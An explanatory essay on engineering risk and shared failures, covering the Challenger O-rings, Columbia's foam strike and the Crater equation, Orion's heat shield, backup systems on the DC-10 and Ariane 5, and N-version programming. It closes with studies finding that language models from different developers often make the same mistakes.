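In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its designers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, concluded that the second O-ring could lose contact with the metal. In a 1979 memo, he called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable".

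NASA nevertheless classified the joint in 1980 as having a backup, but acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. NASA's rules required a backup, so the programme needed a waiver to keep flying, which it granted in March 1983. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that NASA used the written justifications for such waivers to accept designs as they were, with little effort to remove the hazard.

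Managers still believed that the second ring would work if the first failed. Several told the commission that they thought the new classification covered only rare cases in which the parts fitted together badly. They had some basis for their confidence, because Thiokol expected the second ring to work if the first failed within 0.17 seconds of ignition. Between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds the second ring became less likely to work, and after that it had little chance of working. Cold made the first ring more likely to fail late and also stiffened the second, so the two were exposed to a common-cause failure. When Thiokol and Marshall analysed the backup in 1982 and 1983, they considered the dimensions of the joint but not the effect of temperature on the rubber.

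### A 13% chance, by extrapolation

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of the 23 earlier launches that had data. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

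Hoadley had also served on the committee that wrote the 1988 review, and one of its appendices, the National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, sets out a similar calculation step by step. Let p be the probability that hot gas erodes the first ring in a given field joint, and t the joint temperature in °F. At the higher leak-check pressure, the fitted curve is:

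ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

At 53°F this gives p = 0.33, or about two of the six joints, which matches the January 1985 flight. At 31°F it gives p = 0.95.

Erosion alone does not destroy a Shuttle. Gas must also get past the first ring, which had happened in 7 of 24 cases of erosion. It must then erode the second ring, which had happened in 2 of those 7. Finally, the eroded second ring must fail, with a probability the appendix leaves open and which can be called q. For one joint, the chance of failure is:

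0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 × q = 0.079q

The Shuttle's chance of losing at least one of its six joints is 1 − (1 − 0.079q)^6, which is 11% if q is 25% and 39% if q is 100%. The published 13% corresponds to a q of about 29%. No second ring had ever failed in flight, so the flight data were almost no help in choosing q.

The first factor, the 95% chance of erosion, is also uncertain. The council's 90% interval for it runs from 50% to 100%. With q fixed at 25%, the interval for the chance of losing a joint runs from 1% to 12%, and it widens if q also varies.

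These intervals also assume that the curve keeps its shape in the cold. The flights covered only 53 to 81°F, and the estimate for Challenger lies 22 degrees below that range. The only available check is a motor fired at 40°F in 1979. The curve gives each joint an 82% chance of erosion at that temperature, but none eroded. The smoothed putty may have protected them, or the curve may be too steep. Both analyses also came after the accident, when everyone knew which failure to analyze.

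The 13% is therefore too rough for engineers to have defended as a precise forecast. But even a 1% chance of losing the crew to a failure of this joint alone was a strong reason to delay, and that afternoon Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until noon or later the next day.

### One in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from NASA's management. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

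Engineers disagreed about the failure rate of the main engines alone, with those at the manufacturer estimating 1 in 10,000 and those at Marshall 1 in 300. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that crewed flight relied on engineering judgement instead of such statistics.

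Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights between 1981 and 2011 ended in the loss of the orbiter, the second when Columbia broke up in 2003 after damage to its wing.

| | Loss rate per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Actual record | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 | 2 (observed) |

Two losses are too few to estimate the true loss rate precisely. If every flight had carried the same risk, the 95% interval would run from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The engineers' figure falls well within that range, but if management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have shown which figure was right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 there is a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

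### Normalization of deviance

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind the decision the "normalization of deviance". People find a departure from what the design predicts, analyse it, and judge it acceptable. The accepted departure then becomes the baseline for judging the next one. In Vaughan's account, this can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives, because each step looks like normal engineering.

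The O-rings fit this description well. The designers expected no erosion, but a ring eroded on the second flight, in 1981. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that erosion could reach at most 2.3 millimetres and had shown that a ring could still seal with 2.4 millimetres missing, a margin of about 5%. NASA kept flying on that basis. In April 1985 a ring in a different type of joint, at the nozzle, lost 4.3 millimetres. It had never sealed, and the calculation covered only rings that did. Mulloy responded with a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

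Feynman objected to the reasoning behind officials' claim of a safety factor of three, which they based on erosion having gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for cracks. The erosion formula was also a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of those data points were twice the fitted value.

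An obvious argument against Vaughan is that the engineers did object. Ray had been objecting since the 1970s. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his vice president that a field-joint failure could cost lives, and that October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" By Boisjoly's account, no engineer at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching when the decision was made the night before the launch.

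Much of this is compatible with Vaughan's account. Boisjoly told the commission that he had been comfortable flying "under normal circumstances", by which he meant within past experience. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the full history of erosion and concluded that it was safe to continue. Years of accepting damage had left the engineers with little to argue from except the 53°F record. But the last decision was a larger step than those before it, because it took the joint 22 degrees below that record, and the engineers said so.

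Normalization explains why eroded rings no longer stopped a launch, but the reversal that evening had more to do with where the burden of proof lay and who heard about the dispute. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, notes that the commission blamed the accident mainly on poor communication and management at Marshall, and that most later accounts have followed it. Mulloy and his manager treated the matter as settled at their own level and did not tell the officials with final authority over the launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that if he had known of the 53°F recommendation, he would not have launched in colder weather.

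## Columbia and a damage formula outside its tested range

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers could not quantify their worry. Seventeen years later, the engineers assessing damage to another Shuttle, Columbia, had an estimate from a formula that NASA had used for years. It suggested that the Shuttle might burn through on its way home, but the engineers decided that the formula overestimated the damage.

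Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The crew spent 16 days in orbit. On 1 February, as the Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air entered a hole in the front edge of that wing and melted the aluminium inside. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven of its crew died.

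### Debris the design did not allow for

The Shuttle's design basis did not include a foam strike like the one that hit Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, and they required the Shuttle's heat protection to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds. The foam struck Columbia with roughly 15,000 foot-pounds of energy, about 2.5 million times as much. The heat protection materials were far tougher than required, but nobody had tested them against large pieces of foam.

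Foam had been coming off the tank since the first flight in 1981, after which workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. One of the worst places was a ramp of hand-shaped foam where struts joined the tank to the front of the Shuttle. The left-hand ramp lost pieces on 7 of the 72 flights with clear enough pictures to tell, including Columbia's last flight. In 1992 a piece about 26 inches by 10 came off, and that flight returned with the largest area of tile damage in the Shuttle's history, a gouge 9 inches by 4.5 but only half an inch deep.

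As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to see foam damage as a repair job between flights, another case of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. In October 2002, a 240-cubic-inch piece of foam from the same ramp hit one of the boosters carrying Atlantis. NASA set a deadline for finding the cause, then postponed it until after Columbia's planned return. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing its mission, reread the case for continuing to fly after the Atlantis strike. She told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is".

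### The Crater equation

Analysts spotted the impact on film the day after launch. Over the holiday weekend, engineers at Boeing, a contractor on the programme, estimated that the foam measured either 20 × 20 × 2 inches or 20 × 16 × 6 inches and had struck at about 750 feet per second (230 metres per second), at an angle of less than 20 degrees. These estimates proved very accurate.

To work out the damage, they used a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the soft tiles on the Shuttle's underside:

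p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (Sₜ^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

p is the depth of penetration, L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, and ρₚ is its density. V is the part of its velocity at right angles to the surface, and V* is the velocity it needs to break the tile's coating. Sₜ is the tile's compressive strength and ρₜ is its density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments. Penetration increases with the projectile's size, density and speed, and decreases with the tile's strength and density.

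Engineers on the Apollo programme wrote the original equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids, and others adapted it to Shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. NASA mostly used it on launch days, to check whether ice falling from the tank could do any harm. Its validated range was small because the tests behind it used small projectiles, fired at single tiles. Nobody had tested larger ones, because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the Shuttle. The board set the range beside the values for Columbia:

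| | Range for Crater | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of projectile (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter, d (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter, L/d | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density of foam (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |

The foam's shape, density and speed were all within range, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test projectile. Even the 2-inch limit on diameter seems to allow projectiles larger than those tested, since a cylinder 2 inches across and 2 inches long has a volume of 6.3 cubic inches, twice that of the largest one tested.

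The equation gives a depth for a projectile of any size. If L/d and the other terms stay fixed, the predicted depth is proportional to d, so a 6-inch projectile is predicted to go three times as deep as a 2-inch one. That may be a reasonable rule for small debris making a small pit in one tile. But a piece of foam 20 inches long can hit several tiles at once, along with the gaps between them and the structure underneath, and no test had shown whether the rule still held.

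The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to such large debris. Boeing was moving this work from California to Houston that month, and he did not consult the more experienced team in California.

### Conservative for small debris

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. If this was correct, the foam had exposed the Shuttle's aluminium skin, which could burn through during re-entry.

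The engineers discounted the result because they regarded Crater as conservative. In tests with small projectiles, it had predicted deeper holes than were actually made. It also ignored the bottom layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the rest. The engineers judged that the real damage would be milder and assumed that the foam had not reached the skin.

The tests did show that Crater was conservative, but only for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. An equation that overestimates damage in one range can underestimate it in another. Suppose Crater predicts 1.5 times the true depth for a 2-inch projectile, but the true depth grows with d^1.5 instead of d. Going from 2 inches to 6 multiplies the prediction by 3 but the true depth by 5.2. Crater's prediction would then be about 13% too shallow, even though it had overestimated the depth in every test within its range. These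 figures are invented, but the engineers' measurements didn't rule out similar ones.

The argument about the denser layer was better because it rested on a real feature of the tile. But that layer was only one of the things the equation left out, and the engineers had no reason to think that all the other omissions skewed its results in the same direction.

They also misunderstood how to use a conservative tool. If Crater predicts that a lump of ice will do no harm, a launch team can trust the answer, because the real damage should be even smaller. If it predicts serious harm, the damage may not be real, but somebody needs to look more closely. If a team dismisses every bad result because the tool is conservative, no result can ever lead them to stop a flight.

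The engineers were probably right about the tiles. After the accident, investigators fired foam at tiles on a landing-gear door and found insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. Foam hitting that part of Columbia would have struck at about 5 degrees. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an analysis by James Walker of the Southwest Research Institute, explains why the angle matters so much. A tile starts to crush when the pressure on its surface exceeds its strength, and that pressure depends on the foam's velocity at right angles to the tile. For foam traveling at 750 feet per second, that velocity is about 65 feet per second in a 5-degree strike and 270 in a 21-degree one.

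Walker's model also agreed with tests from 1999 that used 1-inch cubes of foam. So small-scale tests could have supported a conclusion about large foam hitting tiles, if the engineers had had a theory of why size made little difference to when damage began. They had no such theory in January 2003, and in any case the foam had hit something other than tiles.

### A 21-degree strike on the leading edge

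The front edges of the wings get far hotter than the underside, up to about 1,650°C. NASA covered each edge with 22 panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard but brittle composite. The team used a separate formula, similar to Crater, for these panels. The formula came from 1984 tests with ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, because engineers then considered ice the only realistic threat.

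This formula predicted that anything striking at more than 15 degrees would go through. Another group had worked out where the foam might have hit. In twelve of its scenarios the foam hit tile, and in just one it hit the leading edge, at 21 degrees.

Foam is much less dense than ice, so the team judged, without further calculation, that it would not penetrate the panel at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this judgement, but nobody analysed the panels further, and the team never fully explained the uncertainty to the mission's managers.

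The comparison with ice did not account for size. One of the test cylinders would have weighed about 0.075 pounds (34 grams). Investigators later estimated that the foam weighed 1.67 pounds (760 grams), more than 20 times as much. Walker's analysis suggests that size matters much more for a panel than for a tile. The whole panel and its supporting rib must bear the total force, which is the pressure multiplied by the contact area. Soft foam may exert less pressure than ice, but a block this big exerts it over a much larger area.

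The team mentioned density but not size, and was otherwise no more cautious about one than the other. Both of its formulas gave alarming results outside their tested range, and both times the team adjusted the result towards the conclusion that the shuttle was safe.

### Requests for pictures

A photograph could have settled much of this. The damage depended heavily on where the foam had struck, and the launch cameras did not show where. One had lost track of the Shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The crew could not see the spot from inside either, because the cabin windows gave no view of the inner eleven panels on each wing. Columbia was flying without a robot arm, so an astronaut would have had to make a spacewalk to inspect it.

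On 17 January, the day they found the strike, the photo analysts asked a Shuttle manager who knew how to request images from the military to seek pictures of the wing in orbit. He agreed to look into it. Two days later Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the Shuttle's thermal protection system, emailed to ask whether the crew would be inspecting the wing. He never received an answer. The damage-assessment team also decided it wanted pictures, but managers declined to request them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three separate requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

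Managers had largely made up their minds before the analysis began. On the first day, they passed on their view that the strike posed no safety issue. At a meeting on 21 January, Ham played down the strike's importance during the flight, saying the team could do little about any damage. She mainly asked whether foam would delay the next launch.

The board disagreed that the crew were beyond help. It described a rescue and a repair that might have brought them home, though neither was certain to work. Suspecting a hole in the wing was reason enough to take pictures, and a formula that predicted penetration, used far outside its tested range, should have raised that suspicion.

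### Firing foam at a wing

Even after the accident, many people doubted that foam could break a panel. Melis, Pereira and colleagues recall in *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort* that little was known about how foam or the panel's carbon-carbon behaved in an impact. They had only four small strips of carbon-carbon to test. Foam did no damage at 397 feet per second, cracked the strips at 555 and 600, and broke a strip in two at 695.

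In full-scale tests at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, a gas gun fired blocks of foam at panels from other Shuttles. The first panel, from Discovery, developed a 5.5-inch crack, which probably would not have let in enough hot air to cause serious damage.

The decisive shot hit a panel 8 taken from Atlantis, the same position where wreckage and sensor data indicated that Columbia's wing had failed. The foam weighed 1.67 pounds and struck at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees, including about 3 degrees to allow for the spin of the real piece. It made a hole roughly 16 inches by 17 (about 41 by 43 centimetres).

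The shot did not exactly replicate the strike, because investigators had to estimate where the foam had landed and aimed to put the greatest load on the panel. The Discovery result also shows how much the damage could vary. But one shot was enough to show that foam of this kind could make a dangerous hole, which was the question during the flight.

NASA kept relying on Crater well into the investigation, and one of its working groups wanted to use the new tests to validate it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found Crater inadequate and recommended models based on the physics of impacts. It also wanted NASA to decide in advance how much damage would trigger an inspection or repair in orbit.

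### Orion's heat shield

NASA has since faced a similar problem with Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts to the Moon and back under its Artemis programme. Orion returned from its first trip around the Moon, the uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022, with damage in more than 100 places on its heat shield. The shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. Pieces of the charred layer had cracked and broken off, some leaving holes more than an inch deep.

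In December 2024 NASA traced the damage to gas trapped inside the Avcoat. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out, and then come in again. Between the dips the surface heated more slowly, so the porous char that normally lets gas escape formed more slowly too. Gas kept building up underneath until the material cracked.

NASA had tested this kind of re-entry on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than Orion experienced. The extra heat produced a porous char that let the gas escape, so the failure did not appear in the tests, even though testing a heat shield at higher heat seems conservative. Orion's damage occurred in milder conditions than those tested, whereas the foam that hit Columbia was far larger than anything in Crater's tests.

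The response was much better than in 2003. Engineers ran 121 heating tests, improved their equipment until they could reproduce the cracking, and found that the naturally porous parts of the Artemis I shield had not cracked. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, agreed about the cause.

The heat shield for the crewed Artemis II mission was already on its capsule. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024) reports that engineers considered changing either the shield or the re-entry path. NASA kept the shield and chose a steeper path, which cut the time Orion spent in the conditions that had caused the cracking. NASA also noted that the cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature behind the damaged Artemis I shield, which was evidence of real margin, though from a single flight. The decision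 remained controversial. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that in January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, spent half a day reviewing it with outside experts before declaring "full confidence".

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and landed safely on 10 April 2026. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported far less heat shield damage than on Artemis I, in line with its ground tests. *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (Lausson, 2026) gives the agency's later count as 9 damaged areas, against 103 on Artemis I. In October, NASA (2026) published a more detailed analysis, which confirmed that the shield had performed as expected.

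A safe landing alone would prove little, since even a capsule with a 50% chance of disaster survives half the time. The fall from 103 damaged areas to 9 is better evidence, because the engineers' explanation of the cracking predicted it. But nearly all of this evidence comes from NASA. Hill publicly described the shield's condition as "highly satisfying" as a member of the agency's safety panel, but he had also led the earlier review.

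The steeper path cut the distance Orion could fly after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, leaving fewer places to land in bad weather, according to *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). From Artemis III onwards, NASA plans to use more porous Avcoat and recover much of that range. Artemis II flew with the older material on a shorter path, so its success provides little evidence of how the new material will perform on a longer one.

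## Backup systems that failed together

Orion has only one heat shield, so NASA had to make sure it would hold. Where engineers can fit a second or third copy of a critical part, the system can survive the failure of one, and the calculated chance of losing them all is extremely small. That calculation is accurate only if the copies fail independently.

### What a third channel adds

Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, either of which can shut it down alone, and each fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in a million.

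The simplest way to allow for common-cause failures is the beta-factor model. In this model, β (beta) is the fraction of each channel's failures that have a shared cause, which was 10% for the town's drainage pumps. If each channel fails with probability q, the chance of losing all n channels is approximately:

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The βq covers shared causes, and the rest covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With q at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, the results are:

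| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 20,000 |

The third channel lowers the risk by less than 2%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes. Halving β would cut the risk almost in half.

The beta-factor model slightly understates the benefit of the third channel. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, as the software company PTC explains in its guide *Beta Factor Model*, but a real flood might reach only two pumps out of three. Risk assessments for US nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One of these, the alpha-factor model, has separate probabilities for losing two components, three components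 and so on.

None of these models can identify the shared causes. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure as requiring both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes several components to it. At Fukushima Daiichi, the cause was a tsunami, and the coupling mechanism was the location of most of the generators in basements. A fall in house prices can couple thousands of mortgages in much the same way.

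### Three hydraulic systems and one fan disk

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 with 296 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet over Iowa when the engine in its tail broke apart. Within about a minute, the pilots had lost all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces.

Each system had its own fluid and drew power from a different engine, and any one should have been enough to fly and land the aircraft. As further backup, pumps could transfer power between systems without mixing their fluid, and a generator driven by the passing air could run another pump. These backups all needed fluid in the systems to work. The crew deployed the generator, but it made no difference because the systems were empty.

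The designers had also kept the pipes apart. System 1 ran down the left side of the fuselage and System 3 down the right. The designers had limited how far back System 3 went in the tail, to reduce its exposure to fragments from the engine there. But each section of the elevators, which tilt the aircraft's nose up and down, drew on two systems in case one failed. All three systems therefore had to run into the tailplane, close to the tail engine.

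The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded from the wreckage that the engine's titanium fan disk had burst, leaving 79 punctures and one large hole in the tailplane (*United Airlines Flight 232*, 1990). Fragments cut the pipes of Systems 1 and 3 on the right-hand side. System 2's pumps were attached to the engine, directly below the fan, and the break-up tore away parts of that system.

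The pilots, helped by an off-duty instructor, steered for 44 minutes by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, but the right wing struck the ground and the aircraft broke up. The crash killed 112 people, one of whom died a month later, and 184 survived. The NTSB had other DC-10 pilots try the same landing in a simulator and concluded that a safe landing had been virtually impossible.

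The disk had contained a flaw since its manufacture in 1971, a small spot with too much nitrogen in the metal. A crack grew from it over 15,503 flights. The disk's approved life was 18,000 flights, a third of the 54,000 that a flawless one had survived in tests. That margin gave little protection against this crack, because engine makers did not have to assume that a disk might contain a hidden flaw. The crack was about half an inch long when United's inspectors last checked the disk, 760 flights before the accident, and they missed it.

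The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had recognised the danger of a burst engine, and in January 1970 it required the DC-10 to have design features that would minimise the damage. On 1 July the manufacturer, Douglas, replied that it had isolated the engines and their systems so well that the chance of one failure harming the others was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted the answer 16 days later. Yet only ten weeks before Douglas replied, a fan disk with the same type of flaw had burst on a DC-8 taking off from Rome. The FAA first published guidance in 1988 on how widely and how hard fragments from a burst engine might fly.

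Douglas, the FAA and United all considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems too unlikely to need an emergency procedure, and crews trained for the loss of two. Disk bursts were not especially rare. Between 1976 and 1983, airliner engines had 52 disk failures in which parts escaped the engine, and 15 of them caused significant or severe damage. Douglas's assurance therefore depended on the fragments missing at least one hydraulic system.

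The NTSB's finding put the missed inspection first. One member, Jim Burnett, dissented, arguing that Douglas should have designed for fragments flying in random directions and that the FAA should have required it to. He pointed out how easily Douglas had fixed the problem afterwards, which seems a strong argument. Less than two months after the crash, the company announced a valve that would close automatically when System 3 ran low on fluid, sealing off its pipes in the tail. The pilots would keep some ailerons and could still adjust the tailplane at half speed. In 1990 the FAA ordered airlines to fit the valve to every DC-10 within a year. The valve protects against a repeat of this accident, but the NTSB noted that it adds no protection when a wing engine causes the damage.

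The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems, though the earlier accidents it listed give mixed evidence on whether a fourth would have helped. A Boeing 747 that hit a lighting structure in 1971 and a Lockheed L-1011 whose fan broke loose in 1981 each lost three of their four systems and landed safely on the last. But in 1985, a 747 in Japan lost all four when a badly repaired bulkhead gave way, and more than 500 people died. The NTSB recommended backup controls with a different source of power, which damage to hydraulic pipes would not disable. An industry task force went further and looked for ways to control an aircraft that had lost all its normal systems, "regardless of the probability of such loss".

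### Two copies of the same mistake

Keeping two units apart does not help if both contain the same error. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. It had two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's position and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other was running as a backup.

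The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. It converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight, and the value became too large to convert.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They believed the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin, so they left them unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

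The calculation helped to align the unit before lift-off and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the developers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

When the conversion failed, the unit shut down, as its specification required. This would have been sensible after a random hardware fault, since a healthy backup could take over. But the backup was running the same program on the same flight, and it had already shut down one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

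For this fault, β (the share of a unit's failures that also disable its identical backups) was effectively 100%, so even ten identical units would not have saved the rocket. The board described the two units as "still healthy" when they switched themselves off.

A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the problem. Instead, engineers had run their full flight simulations with software in place of the units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this choice but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. Those flights had validated the software only at Ariane 4's speeds. The board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off and allowing no sensor to stop sending its best available data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*).

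### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write each unit's software from the same specification and the system follows the majority output. This might not have been enough for Ariane 5, since two teams given a specification without the rocket's trajectory could both have left the same variable unprotected. Even with a good specification, it was unclear whether separately written programs would fail independently.

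*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

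Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The researchers rejected independence with far more than the 99% confidence they had aimed for.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at different universities shared faults, so having taken the same classes does not explain the result. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

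Voting still helped. An average program failed on about 1 test in 1,400, and a majority vote among three failed on about 1 in 25,000, roughly 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on only about 1 in 900,000. In the beta-factor model, β for an average pair of programs was about 2%.

The experiment angered some supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual and the 200 acceptance tests far too few, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study in which 82 faults were found before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

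Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not published the data needed to check for such shared failures. A later experiment led by NASA checked for them, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on that experiment. It is probably the best answer to the complaint about method, because its programs came from a process much closer to the one the critics recommended.

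Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a stronger objection. He complained that the experiment counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. That is true of a rocket in flight, but some systems have a safe state to fall back on. On Swedish railways, for example, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Such a system is in danger when both programs give the same wrong answer.

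Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued more broadly that experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently when software has to be extremely reliable. For instance, if two programs fail together once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run them for about 114,000 years to expect to see one joint failure.

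### Language models with the same wrong answers

Cost was always a major obstacle to writing several versions of the same program. Language models have made this much cheaper, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again. Developers also use one model to check or grade another's work. In both cases, the benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

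Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this for multiple-choice questions:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if they were independent and their accuracy stayed the same. κ is zero when the models agree no more often than independent models would. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions, mostly because both were right. If they agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

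The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This was true on both question sets, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. This is close to what Joseph had asked for.

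| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

"By chance" means choosing at random among the wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would probably agree more often than that. The gap therefore overstates how much the models resemble one another in particular. But the reason for the agreement matters little to someone relying on a second model as a backup. These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of β.

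Choosing models from different companies only partly reduced the overlap in their errors. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8, but a typical pair that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models again had more similar errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

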